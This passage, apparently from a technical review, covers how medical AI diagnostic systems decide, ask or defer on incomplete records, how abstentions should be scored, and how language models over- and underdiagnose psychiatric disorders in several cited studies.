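3. It then had to name a disease or defer, and could not ask again.

The three models behaved very differently on the same records.

| First action | Qwen 3.8 27B | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT 5.6 Terra |
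|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 18.5% | 65.0% | 53.5% |
| Ask | 65.0% | 33.5% | 21.0% |
| Defer | 16.5% | 1.5% | 25.5% |
| Ask when the record was already complete | 50% | 6% | 2% |

In 137 of the 200 records, at least two models chose different actions. In the most common disagreement, which occurred in 45 records, Qwen asked a question while Gemini and GPT named a disease. All three models received the same definitions of the three actions, so the definitions alone did not determine when a model should ask. Some of the difference may come from the settings, since GPT ran with reasoning switched off and the other two ran on default settings. DDXPlus also has no reference answer for the best action, so we can't tell from the rates which model chose better.

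Yang and Wu then checked whether Qwen asked good questions by comparing each question it chose with one drawn at random from the same list. They did this for the 105 records in which Qwen asked a question and something was still hidden.

| After one answer | Qwen's question | Random question |
|---|---|---|
| Named a disease | 71 (68%) | 60 (57%) |
| Correct | 46 (44%) | 40 (38%) |
| Wrong | 25 (24%) | 20 (19%) |
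| Deferred | 34 (32%) | 45 (43%) |

Qwen's own questions led to 11 more diagnoses than randomly drawn ones, 6 of them correct and 5 wrong. Yang and Wu call even the rise in diagnoses inconclusive, because it was just significant on one statistical test and just short of significance on another (p = 0.052). In 24 of the 105 records, the random draw picked the same question as Qwen. In the other 81, Qwen's choice led to a better outcome 16 times and a worse one 16 times, if deferring counts as better than a wrong diagnosis. The answer to a question can therefore make a model more likely to give a diagnosis without making that diagnosis more likely to be correct.

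The last comparison was with a version of Qwen that could only name a disease or abstain.

| Outcome over 200 records | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

When Qwen could ask, 14 of the 32 diagnoses it had got wrong in the simpler version became correct or went to a clinician. But it no longer gave the correct diagnosis in 43 of the 105 records it had got right. Wrong diagnoses fell only from 32 to 30, because at least 12 new ones appeared in records where the simpler version had been right or had abstained. The share of Qwen's diagnoses that were correct fell from 77% to 72%.

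Separating the complete records from the incomplete ones makes the result look worse. In the 50 records with all the evidence shown, wrong diagnoses fell from 9 to 2, but in half of these records Qwen had asked for information that did not exist, and the study counted them as unresolved. In the 150 records with some evidence hidden, where a question could help, wrong diagnoses rose from 23 to 28. Across both groups, most of the errors came after a question. Qwen was right in 32 of the 37 records where it named a disease at once and in 46 of the 71 where it did so after one answer.

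The records that prompted a question were presumably harder, so some drop in accuracy is expected. But the test also made Qwen stop asking after one answer, and it then chose to diagnose about two-thirds of the time. Builders should have the software reply "no further information available" when nothing is left to find, so that the model has to choose another action. After each answer, the model should have to meet the same standard for a diagnosis as before, and be able to choose a broader category if it falls short. Yang and Wu's models could only choose a single disease from the list or defer.

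Asking the patient also won't help if the model lacks medical knowledge. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues look up relevant medical concepts only for the questions on which the model abstains. A diagnostic system could have the model state whether it is missing a fact about the patient or a fact about medicine, then ask the patient in the first case and look the fact up in the second.

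### Questions to the clinician

When details are missing, hospital documentation specialists send clinicians written queries about a diagnosis, its severity or another detail that affects the code. Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026) automated these queries at Amazon in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*. Their system drafts a note or a set of ICD-10 codes from the transcript of a visit, asks one question of at most 20 words, and updates the draft. It repeats this up to a set number of times, and asks nothing if no question is worth asking.

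One study examined why facts were missing from draft notes for 3,000 real primary care visits. About 33% of the missing facts were in the patient's electronic record, and 15% were in the transcript but the drafting model had dropped them. Roughly 47% were things a clinician could supply in a few words, mostly examination findings that nobody had said aloud. Nearly half of the gaps could therefore be filled by searching the record and transcript better, without asking the clinician.

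The table shows how the questions affected the results for the real visits. The coding score is F1, as in Yuan and colleagues' test, and note completeness is the share of facts in the reference note that appeared in the draft.

| Questions allowed | ICD-10 coding score | Note completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.4 | 46.9% |
| 1 | 38.7 | 48.2% |
| 3 | 43.0 | 48.7% |
| 5 | 44.3 | 48.8% |

Asking questions improved coding much more than note writing, and more than half of the gain came from the first question. For notes, simple yes-or-no questions and requests for a single fact were enough. Coding also benefited from harder questions with several possible answers, such as which side of the body a condition affects or whether it is acute.

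These gains are probably larger than a hospital would see. The "clinician" was another language model with access to the correct codes and their descriptions, although the researchers blocked it from revealing the codes. It always had the information needed to answer and was always available. A real clinician may not have checked the detail, and queries are already a known burden on doctors.

Even with this ideal helper, about 9% of 21,309 questions made the result worse. In 39% of those cases, the model asked about something already settled, and in another 23% it asked for detail that the visit did not support. In 40% of the harmful cases, the reply added nothing, but the model rewrote its draft anyway. In 32%, the reply included a side of the body, subtype or other detail that the visit had not established.

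Unsupported detail is the greater danger for unspecified diagnoses. A clinician asked "Mild, moderate or severe?" may pick one to be helpful, and the record then contains a severity that nobody assessed. Adding "not assessed" to the choices lets the clinician reply honestly, and the model can then keep 6A70.5. Ordinary software can prevent the needless rewrites by changing only the field the question was about, or nothing if the reply was "not assessed".

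### Replies that contain opinions

ROUNDS also tested how models handle a reply that contains someone's opinion instead of a finding. The model received the case one piece at a time, gave a diagnosis after the last piece, and was then told that other people favoured a particular diagnosis, which was wrong. No new symptom or test result came with the opinion, and the prompt allowed the model to abstain throughout.

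All seven models had lower final accuracy when the wrong opinion came from "experienced clinicians" than when it came from medically untrained neighbours, by 5 to 38 percentage points. When GPT-5-mini was given the clinicians' opinion, 116 of its correct diagnoses became wrong and 43 became abstentions. About 88% of the new wrong diagnoses matched the clinicians' suggestion. In a further check on GPT-5-mini that changed only the description of the source, final accuracy was still lower with clinicians, at 64.9% against 71.8%.

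It is reasonable to give weight to an experienced clinician, who will often be right. In another part of the test, the prompt described five clinicians who disagreed, and the models' accuracy rose as more of the five supported the correct diagnosis. Six of the seven models abstained most often when two of the five supported it. Their abstention therefore depended partly on how the clinicians were divided, although the patient's findings were the same each time. Most of the models were small, and ROUNDS did not test how they revise a diagnosis after a new finding.

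A system that asks questions should, for safety, ask for findings rather than opinions about the diagnosis. The model can compare the answer to "Has the patient ever had several days of unusually high energy and little need for sleep?" with the criteria, but it may simply adopt the opinion it gets by asking "Could this be bipolar disorder?" If a clinician volunteers a diagnosis, the system can store it separately, ask which finding supports it, and defer if they still disagree.

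### An order of steps

Possible emergencies come first. If a dangerous condition passes its low cut-off for a warning, the system should alert a clinician before it asks anything else. For other cases, these steps put the findings on abstention and asking into a workable order:

1. **Search.** Look for the missing fact in the whole record, including old notes.
2. **Ask.** If the fact is still missing, ask for it when somebody can supply it and the reply could change the diagnosis or the treatment. To check this, work out the answer the system would give after each possible reply. If all the answers lead to the same care, skip the question.
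3. **Update.** Change only what the reply establishes, then repeat the first two steps until no useful question is left or the question limit is reached.
4. **Fall back.** If the record supports a diagnosis but not its details, give the most specific permitted answer that it does support.
5. **Defer.** If it supports no diagnosis, record the symptoms, list the missing facts and pass the case to a clinician.

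For the example patient, the first questions should be about the other symptoms of depression, because severity matters only if there is a depressive episode. The later questions depend on the answers to these.

| What is still missing | Can somebody supply it? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Other symptoms and daily functioning | Yes, the patient | Ask |
| Past mania, once the symptoms point to depression | Yes, the patient or a relative | Ask, because a history of mania would change the diagnosis |
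| Severity, with a single episode established | No, the patient has left | Record 6A70.5 |
| Earlier depression, with a depressive disorder established | No, the patient is unsure and there are no old records | Record 6A7Z |
| Other symptoms | No, the patient has stopped replying | Record low mood and poor sleep, and defer |

A prompt for the same order could read:

> Use only facts from the record and from replies to your questions. Never treat a missing finding as a negative one. If a missing fact could change the diagnosis or treatment and someone can supply it, ask for that one fact. If nobody can, give the most specific permitted answer that the facts support. If they support no diagnosis, record the symptoms, list what is missing and defer to a clinician.

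Nobody has tested this exact wording. A builder can test it by deleting the severity from a record, as suggested for confidence signals. The model should give the specific code when it has the full record, and ask for the severity when that has been deleted. If the reply is "not assessed", the model should give the unspecified code. Testing both versions of the record also shows whether the prompt has merely made the model reluctant to answer, as the stricter rule partly did with Grok 3.

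## Scoring fallback answers

A test of a diagnostic model has to score abstentions and broader answers as well as right and wrong diagnoses. Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, has no natural way to count an abstention. If the tester counts abstentions as wrong, the model loses nothing by guessing, and if the tester leaves them out, the model scores best by answering only the case it is surest of.

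Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a disorder. A model that must answer either "disorder" or "no disorder" correctly diagnoses 160 of them, wrongly rules out the disorder in 40 and wrongly diagnoses 120 people who don't have it. When the same model may abstain, it gives no answer for 250 patients, 60 of whom have the disorder. Among the rest, it correctly diagnoses 120, wrongly rules out the disorder in 20 and wrongly diagnoses 30.

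| | Must answer | May abstain, answered cases | May abstain, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients counted | 1,000 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Have the disorder | 200 | 140 | 200 |
| Correctly named | 160 | 120 | 120 |
| Missed diagnoses | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Overdiagnoses | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 86% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 57% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 93% | 70% |

Sensitivity is only 60% in the third column, which includes the 60 affected patients who got no answer. The first two columns alone make abstaining look like an improvement on every measure. The abstaining model's accuracy is higher than the other model's if the 250 abstentions are excluded (93%), but lower if they are counted (70%).

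The model abstained on the right sort of case. If its other 750 answers stayed the same, it was right about only 140 of these 250 patients (56%) when it had to answer, which is little better than tossing a coin. But a clinician would have to find at least 40 of the 60 affected patients in this group for the model and clinician together to identify as many as the model did when it had to answer.

The 70% in the last row is the model's correct coverage, the share of all cases that it answers correctly. A model can't raise this figure by abstaining, so it is a useful check on the error rate among answered cases, which a model can lower just by answering fewer of them.

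### Risk-coverage curves

The table describes a single cut-off. To evaluate every possible cut-off, a tester sorts the cases from most to least confident and calculates the error rate for the first case, the first two, and so on. Plotting these error rates against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve. With a useful confidence signal, the curve starts low and rises as the model answers harder cases.

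In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured such a curve for a system that separates abnormal from normal images of the digestive tract. The system averages the outputs of five neural networks and abstains when the result is too close to 50%. The researchers trained it on 837 images of one size and tested it on 5,909 images of other sizes to simulate a change of equipment.

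| Coverage | Images answered | Images deferred | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,477 | 4,432 | 85.2% | 14.8% |
| 50% | 2,954 | 2,955 | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| 75% | 4,432 | 1,477 | 72.7% | 27.3% |
| 100% | 5,909 | 0 | 68.3% | 31.7% |

The area under the risk-coverage curve summarizes the curve in one number. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that this number is the average error rate over evenly spaced levels of coverage, so lower is better. The endoscopy system's area is about 0.21.

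An area is hard to interpret without a baseline. Riad, Denais and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Speech Analysis for Risk Detection of Depression, Anxiety, Insomnia, and Fatigue*, used speech recordings to predict whether people would score above a threshold on a depression questionnaire. They reported an area of 0.28 on 131 people and called it their best result. But 42 of the 131 were above the threshold, so if "risk" here means the error rate, a model that put everyone below the threshold and assigned confidence at random would have an area of about 0.32.

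Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the area under the risk-coverage curve also gives too much weight to a few confident mistakes. They propose dividing the undetected errors at each cut-off by all cases instead of by the answered ones. Four answers, one of them wrong, are enough to show the difference.

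| Position of the wrong answer | Usual area | Traub and colleagues' area |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Least confident | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the last column, each step up the ranking adds the same amount. In the usual version, the final step alone adds 0.25, because the error rate is 100% when the only answer is wrong. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence signals on six datasets, and using their measure instead of the usual one substantially changed the ranking of the signals on five of them.

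Both areas are for comparing methods. A hospital that has already chosen a cut-off needs the error rate at that cut-off. In the 1,000-patient example, 6.7% of the answers given are wrong (50 of 750), and 5% of all patients get a wrong answer (50 of 1,000).

### Disease among the deferred cases

The endoscopy system looks much safer at 25% coverage than at full coverage, since its accuracy was 85.2% instead of 68.3%. Most of that gain came from normal images. It correctly classified 98.5% of the normal images it answered, but its sensitivity was only 61.1%, so it called about four in ten of the abnormal ones normal.

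The published rates also imply that about 525 of the 1,477 answered images were abnormal, out of roughly 2,480 abnormal images in the whole test. The system deferred about 79% of the abnormal images and correctly named about 13%. When it had to answer everything, it correctly named 42% or 46% (the paper gives both figures). Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues say that most of the remaining work of finding disease is in the deferred images, which must go to an expert. They suggest choosing the coverage that keeps sensitivity above a set minimum. But if that minimum applies only to answered cases, the system could meet it while deferring nearly all the disease, so a builder should also limit how much disease the system may defer.

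Abstentions can also be more common for some conditions than for others. The system was much less certain about mild ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the bowel, than about polyps or severe inflammation of the gullet. At 25% overall coverage, it could therefore give almost no answers for patients with colitis.

In other systems, abstentions fall mostly on patients without the condition. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Classification of Adamantinomatous Craniopharyngioma from Preoperative MRI*, Prince, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) tested a model that recognizes one type of childhood brain tumour. Ten of its 12 abstentions were for patients with other tumours. The test had only 33 patients, so the proportion is very uncertain, but a high abstention rate alone is clearly not a measure of how much disease the model left undiagnosed.

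### Partial credit for the right family

A fallback answer can be correct but incomplete. *MTDiag* (2026), a set of diagnostic conversations for testing models, gives the example of a model that answers I21.0, a heart attack, when the patient's code is I21.02, which also identifies the artery. *MTDiag* classes this answer as lacking detail rather than as being in the wrong category.

*H-DDx* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) builds a score on this idea. It expands both the model's diagnoses and the reference diagnoses by adding every category above each one in the ICD-10 tree. The score is an F1 that combines the share of the model's codes in the reference set with the share of the reference codes in the model's set.

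Suppose the patient has a moderate depressive episode, F32.1 in ICD-10. The reference contains four codes, F32.1 and the category, block and chapter above it. Single answers would score as follows.

| Answer | Codes in the expanded answer | Codes that match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F32.1, moderate | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| F32, depressive episode | 3 | 3 | 0.86 |
| F32.9, unspecified | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
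| F32.0, mild | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| "Mental disorder" (the chapter) | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |

The official unspecified code, F32.9, scores no better than the wrong severity, so a model that would otherwise use it can't lower its score by guessing a severity. The bare category F32 means almost the same thing and scores 0.86. A model that always answered F32 would outscore one that always named a severity, unless the second model was right more than about 43% of the time. The software that turns written answers into codes can also affect the score. In Lim and colleagues' own check, clinicians coded "sleep disorder" as G47.9, the unspecified code, but the software chose the category G47.

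They used the score to compare 22 models, which listed five possible diagnoses for each of 730 synthetic patients. MediPhi, a small medical model, ranked 20th by ordinary accuracy and second by this score. But all the scores were between 0.29 and 0.37, so a small difference could move a model many places.

One of Lim and colleagues' cases involves a woman with bronchiectasis (permanently widened airways). GPT-4o named the condition and scored 0.21, while MediPhi did not name it and scored 0.57. The reference was a list of five plausible diagnoses, which expands to 13 codes. MediPhi's list expands to 15 codes, of which 8 match, mainly because it included bronchitis, tuberculosis and lung cancer. GPT-4o's expands to 16, of which only 3 match. Lim and colleagues regard MediPhi's list as more coherent. It may be more useful to a doctor who is still considering the possibilities, but it omits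 the disease the patient has. Builders should therefore report separately how often a model's list includes the true diagnosis.

Simpler forms of partial credit have the same weakness. Suppose 100 patients each have a single depressive episode, with the severity recorded for 70 and missing for 30. A test gives 1 point for the right severity, 0.8 for "unspecified" and 0 for the wrong severity. A model that names a severity is right for 56 of the 70 patients whose severity is recorded and, by guessing, for 12 of the other 30.

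| Model | Points out of 100 | Answers that match what the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "unspecified" | 80 | 30 |
| Always names a severity | 68 | 56 |
| Names a severity only when it is on record | 80 | 86 |

The first model does not use severity information, yet it ties with the best one. The last column breaks the tie by changing which answers count as correct. "Unspecified" is an error when the record gives the severity, and it gets full credit when the record doesn't. In that second case "moderate" is an error, even if a later interview confirms that the severity was moderate. A tester can then weight the errors by how serious they are, as in the fallback rule.

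*ClinDEF* (2025), a test in which models question a simulated patient, awards up to 30 points for accuracy. A diagnosis based on insufficient evidence can still get all 30 if the model marks it as preliminary and justifies this. A vague answer gets only 10 to 15.

### The reference answer

To score answers this way, a tester needs to know what each record supports, which the patient's final diagnosis does not show. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) likewise has raters judge a list of possible diagnoses by the information available at the time.

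Experts have to judge both the diagnosis and whether each record contains enough information to support it, as the two psychiatrists in Presacan and colleagues' study did. One workable procedure is to give each expert exactly what the model will see, without later notes or test results, and ask for the most specific answer that information supports and what facts are missing. The experts should work independently and not see the model's answer. If the final diagnosis is known, the tester stores it in a separate field and uses it to calculate sensitivity and positive predictive value.

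The sufficiency labels can be used to calculate under- and over-abstention. Suppose experts judge that 240 of the 1,000 records contain too little information, and the model abstains on 180 of these. It answers the other 60, so its under-abstention rate is 60/240 = 25%. Its remaining 70 abstentions are on the 760 sufficient records, an over-abstention rate of 9%. Neither rate is useful alone, because a model can reduce under-abstention to zero by always abstaining, or over-abstention to zero by never abstaining.

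Experts will disagree about some labels. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* measured how much ten physicians disagreed when they marked models' answers to exam-style questions. On average, any two physicians gave the same mark 84% of the time. Their kappa was 0.61, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed far less on how difficult the questions were, scoring 0.21 on a similar scale. These physicians could see a reference answer while marking. Whether a record contains enough information is less clearly defined and has no answer key, so a tester should expect more disagreement about it and measure it.

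Two physicians marked each answer to most of the questions. When they did not reach a majority, a tenth physician also marked the answer, which settled 2,537 of 2,770 open cases. The researchers left out the 2% of answers that still had no majority. Leaving them out is sensible when marking exam answers, but disputed records are often the most interesting ones in a test of abstention. A tester can keep these records as a separate group, accept either expert's label, and report the model's results with and without them.

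### Language models as judges

Expert marking is slow, so many researchers have a language model do it. In the German study, nine models marked the same 19,000 answers as the physicians. Gemini 3 Flash agreed best with the physicians' majority, with a kappa of 0.69. A single physician compared with the majority of the other nine had a kappa of 0.71. Combining the votes of five models barely improved agreement.

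Four of the five models that marked their own answers also scored them higher than models from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, scored its own answers lower. In five of six comparisons, models also favoured answers from another model in their own family, by 4 to 12 points. A builder should choose a judge from a different family, particularly when comparing versions of a system that differ by only a few points.

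In this study, physicians and models could abstain from marking an answer to indicate that they lacked the expertise to judge it. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most about 0.5% of answers overall, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Models that abstain so rarely are a questionable choice for judging whether another model should have expressed uncertainty.

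The marking instructions can be a bigger problem than the judge. Under the German guidelines, an answer was incorrect if it was too vague to establish that it was right. That is fair for an exam question with one known answer, but a judge with the same instructions might mark "depressive disorder, unspecified" wrong even if the record supported nothing more specific. To measure ordinary accuracy, Lim and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-4o, the predicted and true diagnoses and asked only for a yes or no on whether the prediction was correct, so the judge had to decide how to score a broader diagnosis. A better prompt gives the judge the most specific answer that experts think the record supports and asks it to choose between "matches", "too broad", "too specific" and "wrong family". If the model answers in codes from a fixed list, ordinary software can make the comparison without a judge.

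### Counting inconclusive results

Scans and laboratory tests also produce results that are neither positive nor negative, and medical researchers have long argued about how to count them. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, distinguish invalid results from valid but inconclusive ones. A result is invalid if the test failed, for example because the sample was contaminated. It is valid but inconclusive if the test worked and the answer lies between positive and negative, so repeating the test should give the same result. For a diagnostic model, a corrupted file gives an invalid result, while an abstention on a readable but incomplete record is valid but inconclusive.

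One example is a CT scan for bladder cancer that was inconclusive for 15% of patients. The scan's positive predictive value was 99% when the researchers excluded these patients. It fell to 58% when they counted inconclusive scans as positive, because doctors would have to examine these patients further, just like those with a positive scan.

Shinkins and colleagues recommend publishing the valid results as a table with three rows instead of two. For the 1,000 patients it looks like this:

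| Model's answer | Has the disorder | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Disorder | 120 | 30 |
| Abstains | 60 | 190 |
| No disorder | 20 | 580 |

From these six numbers, readers can count the abstentions in whatever way they think right.

| How the 250 abstentions count | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 86% | 95% | 80% |
| As "disorder" | 90% | 72.5% | 45% |
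| As "no disorder" | 60% | 96% | 80% |
| All as errors | 60% | 72.5% | 35% |
| All as correct | 90% | 96% | 86% |

Specificity is the share of people without the disorder whom the model correctly clears. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends counting all fallback answers as errors, a method called "intention to diagnose". This prevents an inflated score, but it also treats the 190 healthy people sent to a clinician as overdiagnoses, although nobody has diagnosed them with anything. Shinkins and colleagues prefer to score these answers by what would happen to the patients. The second row applies if everyone the model defers gets the same work-up as a positive case, and the third applies if nobody follows them up.

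Sometimes the experts cannot settle the diagnosis either. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes a table with a third column for such patients. Without that column, a tester has to drop these patients or force a label on them, and they are probably the ones for whom abstention was most appropriate.

Reporting standards require less than this. STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, is a checklist for studies of medical tests, and *STARD 2015* describes its items as a minimum. One item covers how the researchers handled indeterminate results. EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results* says that authors should always report how often these occurred and why, and that they have made up as much as 40% of results for some tests. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni,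 Liu and colleagues, 2025) added or changed 18 items for AI. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* keeps the item on indeterminate results and has others on missing data, the people who labelled the cases, and whether the researchers fixed the cut-offs in advance. A study could drop every abstention, say so, and still satisfy the item on indeterminate results.

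Many studies don't properly report inconclusive results or how they handled missing data. In the reviews that Shinkins and colleagues examined, only 35% of 1,156 studies reported inconclusive results properly. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* found that fewer than 20% of 114 radiology studies explained how they handled inconclusive results. *Transparency and completeness of reporting of depression screening tool accuracy studies* judged that 76% of studies inadequately reported how they handled missing data.

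### Ungradable images

Invalid results are a particular problem in autonomous retinal screening, in which software checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. The software can't diagnose patients whose photographs are too blurred to grade. Suppose 1,000 people are screened and 100 of them have eye disease. The software can't grade the photographs of 60 people, 15 of whom have the disease, and it detects the disease in 76 of the other 85 people who have it.

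| How the 60 ungradable patients count | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Left out | 76/85 = 89% |
| As referred to an eye doctor | 91/100 = 91% |
| As sent home | 76/100 = 76% |

Referral protects these patients but also sends 45 people without the disease to an eye doctor, and a trial should count those 45 as unnecessary referrals. If the staff take a second photograph instead, the trial should report how many patients still have no gradable photograph.

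In this example, disease is more common among the ungradable patients (25%) than among the rest (9%). That can happen whenever whatever spoils the image is related to the illness. Shinkins and colleagues mention a heart ultrasound study in which image readability was related to the weight of the calcified valve. Leaving out such images removes some of the sickest or most difficult patients from the test.

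In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, a study of heart scans, 78 of the 285 blood vessels could not be evaluated. Including those vessels in the analysis lowered the positive predictive value from 56% to 27% and accuracy from 87% to 66%. The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that were correct, stayed at 95%, so a negative result was still reliable for ruling out disease.

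### Figures to demand

A buyer or reviewer should ask for at least the following figures. The right-hand column shows the values available from the 1,000-patient example.

| Figure | In the example |
|---|---|
| Answers by true diagnosis, with abstentions in their own row | The six numbers in the three-row table |
| Coverage, overall and for each condition | 75% overall |
| Error rate among answered cases and among all cases | 6.7% and 5% |
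| Sensitivity among answered cases and among all affected patients | 86% and 60% |
| Positive predictive value, with the share of patients who have the disorder | 80%, with 20% affected |
| Correct coverage | 70% |
| Share of deferred patients who have the disorder | 24% (60 of 250) |
| Under-abstention and over-abstention | 25% and 9% |
| Accuracy at each level of the tree, with the share of answers given at that level | Does not apply to a yes-or-no answer |
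| Agreement between experts on the diagnosis and on whether the information suffices | To be measured |
| Technical failures, with causes | None |
| Results of a model that must always answer and, if there are codes, of one that always answers "unspecified" | 80% sensitivity and 57% positive predictive value when it must answer |

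## Missed diagnoses and overdiagnosis in psychiatric tests

Psychiatry is the best-studied case of language models diagnosing too much or too little from incomplete information. Psychiatrists have few tests like the blood test a doctor can order for a suspected heart attack. Presacan and colleagues point out that psychiatrists depend on behaviour and on what patients report, which may be inconsistent or incomplete.

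The criteria for different disorders also overlap. *MentalBench* explains that to distinguish schizoaffective disorder from major depression, a clinician has to know whether the psychotic symptoms have lasted at least two weeks without a major mood episode. Many psychiatric codes include severity, so a model can recognize depression and still choose the wrong code.

Few studies test models on new patients. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a systematic review, found 29 studies of screening and diagnosis. Fourteen reused existing records or interviews, 13 used vignettes (short written cases) or other simulations, and only two collected new data from people.

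### Decision trees and direct questions

*Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using a language model to diagnose patients in vignettes from a book of DSM-5-TR teaching cases. In the direct version, the model read the case and listed the patient's diagnoses. In the other, it worked through decision trees from a handbook, written by experts, for ruling each disorder in or out.

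Dolan (2026) reports in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions*, an article for the news site PsyPost, that the researchers turned each tree into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom had lasted a certain time. Each answer determined which branch to follow towards a diagnosis. The researchers used some of their 93 vignettes to refine the questions and the rest to test GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, the best of the three with direct questions. The last two rows are calculated from the first two, assuming that both percentages apply to the pooled diagnoses.

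| | Direct question | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 76.7% | 70.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 40.4% | 65.3% |
| Missed diagnoses per 100 conditions present | 23 | 29 |
| Overdiagnoses per 100 conditions present | 113 | 38 |

With the direct question, GPT-4o gave more wrong diagnoses than right ones. The trees removed about two-thirds of the wrong ones and added about six missed diagnoses per 100 conditions. The increase in missed diagnoses was not statistically significant for GPT-4o, but sensitivity fell significantly in four of the study's six experiments. Positive predictive value rose in all six.

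The trees needed a lot of adjustment. Dolan reports that the models at first confused substance use with medication side effects and misread terms such as "ego-dystonic" (at odds with how a person sees themselves). Anyone who copies the method should therefore test each question separately.

Yes-or-no questions also give the model no way to indicate that a fact is missing. That matters little for a teaching case, which usually includes everything the diagnosis needs, but with a hospital record the model might answer "no" about mania because nobody had asked the patient about it. Adding "not recorded" as a third answer would fix this, and the branch where the tree stopped for lack of information would show how specific the diagnosis can be. Sarma told Dolan that performance would probably be "much worse in the real world".

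### A second check on the list

Newer models may do some of this ruling out by themselves. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, 2026) tested two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and two ordinary models from the same companies. The test used 106 vignettes from the same book, whose authors had given them 163 diagnoses in total.

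Each model first listed its diagnoses. It then compared them in pairs and decided whether the patient needed both or whether one explained the other better. If it chose only one, the other came off the list.

| Model | Overdiagnoses before | Overdiagnoses after | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 133 | 79 | 39 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 108 | 72 | 38 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 86 | 67 | 36 | 42 |
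| o3-pro (reasoning) | 48 | 40 | 28 | 37 |

The check can only remove diagnoses, so it helps most when the first list is too long. Gemini 2.5 Flash began with 257 diagnoses, and the check removed 54 wrong ones and 3 right ones. o3-pro began with 183, and the check removed 8 wrong ones and 9 right ones. Across all four models, the check significantly raised positive predictive value and did not significantly change sensitivity, but for o3-pro it did slightly more harm than good if missed and wrong diagnoses count equally.

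The reasoning models made fewer errors of both kinds before any check. o3-pro made 60 fewer overdiagnoses than GPT-4.1 and missed 10 fewer diagnoses. But the models probably differ in more than their reasoning, and the difference in sensitivity between reasoning and non-reasoning models was not statistically significant.

One vignette described a person with no disorder, and every model diagnosed one. The prompt made this mistake likely because it introduced each case as "a patient with one or more psychiatric DSM-5-TR diagnoses". The second check couldn't correct it because it compares diagnoses and stops when only one is left. A single vignette is too few to estimate an error rate, but anyone who copies this design will build a system that never concludes a person has no disorder.

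Models can also miss disorders. *Patterns vs. Patients*, the study of personality disorders, included "healthy" among the possible labels. GPT-4o wrongly called people healthy 10 times, GPT-4.1 did so 5 times, and the versions of GPT-5 did so 2 or 3 times each. The mental health professionals did so 4 times, largely because they often found too little evidence for a personality disorder in what the person had written. Their "healthy" label could therefore mean either that the person seemed well or that the text was insufficient for a diagnosis.

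*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026), a study of psychiatric screening from interviews, raises another possible cause of missed diagnoses. A model may detect the symptoms but give them less weight because the person seems to be coping or has good support. This is sometimes correct, since a depressive episode has to impair functioning, but a person can keep a job and still be ill.

Sarma instructed the models to give diagnoses "without specifiers or modifiers" and removed any they added during scoring. In DSM-5-TR, the severity of depression is a specifier. A model that labeled a mild episode severe would have scored the same as one that labeled it mild, so the study did not test severity.

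The vignettes make the models look better in other ways. They contain more information than clinicians usually have, and all but one of the patients are ill, which raises positive predictive value. The models might also have seen the book during training. To check, Sarma gave each model the beginning of every vignette and asked for the next sentences. No model reproduced a sentence exactly, which makes memorization less likely but does not rule it out.

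### Hospital notes revealed in stages

Real notes are less complete. Presacan and colleagues built their test, Safe-Psych, from the 1,048 Romanian notes mentioned earlier, all on adults admitted to a psychiatric hospital. Each note has three to five of these sections: the presenting symptoms, the psychiatric history, a psychiatrist's examination, a psychologist's examination and other relevant illnesses. The model can receive the whole note or one section at a time.

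The two psychiatrists decided whether each note supported a diagnosis and, if so, from which section on. A third settled their disagreements. These judgments determine the right action at every stage:

- **Clarify:** ask for more information until the note supports a diagnosis.
- **Diagnose:** give a diagnosis from that section on.
- **Abstain:** give no diagnosis if the note is complete and still doesn't support one.

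The researchers did not use the hospital's diagnoses as the reference, because the treating doctors had met the patients and may have known things that were not in the notes.

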